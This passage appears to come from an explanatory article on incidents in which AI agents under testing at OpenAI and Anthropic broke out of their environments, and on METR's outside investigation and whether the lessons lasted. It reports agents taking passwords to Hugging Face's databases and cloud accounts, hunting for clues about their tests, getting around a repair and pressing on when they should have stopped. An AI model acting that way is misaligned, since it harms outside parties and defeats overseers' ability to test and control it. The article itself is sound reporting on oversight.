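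Outside investigators can help, but their work has limits. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier training and the later attack on its own systems, and it could remove confidential material from their report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important without this being noted in the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and people took some time to notice the agents' errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no deception by the agents but accepts that it couldn't rule it out.

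Nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The public cases are those that somebody noticed and a company chose to describe, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

### Did the lessons last?

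People who trust in learning by experience can find support in these events. The harm was limited to stolen data, compromised computers and the cost of cleaning up, and the companies accepted weeks of expensive delay to prevent a repeat. Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's failure, starting its own review two days after OpenAI's announcement, in time to stop its own faulty tests. These were the kind of early-warning failures that Christiano and Marks hoped for, because the agents were clumsy and left a record. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5, and in November the company delayed its next training run without waiting for an incident.

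People who doubt that approach can point to the same events. OpenAI had signs of trouble for more than two months before the break-in, and restarted its tests a day after a repair that the agents soon got around. Anthropic took at least six months to find its earliest breach, and its first explanation of the others did not hold up for long. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again in September, after the company had spent the summer on security.

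The doubters have the stronger case on timing, since only one of the four lags was much shorter than the gap between models. Whether companies learn depends on what they are trying to correct. They closed particular security holes in days, but they have made less progress against agents' tendency to keep going when they should stop, which lay behind the failures. Later models are likely to share that tendency. A fair test of the new training would check for a different kind of failure in an environment that neither company has rebuilt. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

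The companies also had little control over how much harm the agents did. By 12 July the agents held passwords to Hugging Face's databases, its staff messaging system and its cloud accounts. They used this access to look for clues about a test. Hugging Face shut them out before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage in the nine days before OpenAI made the connection.
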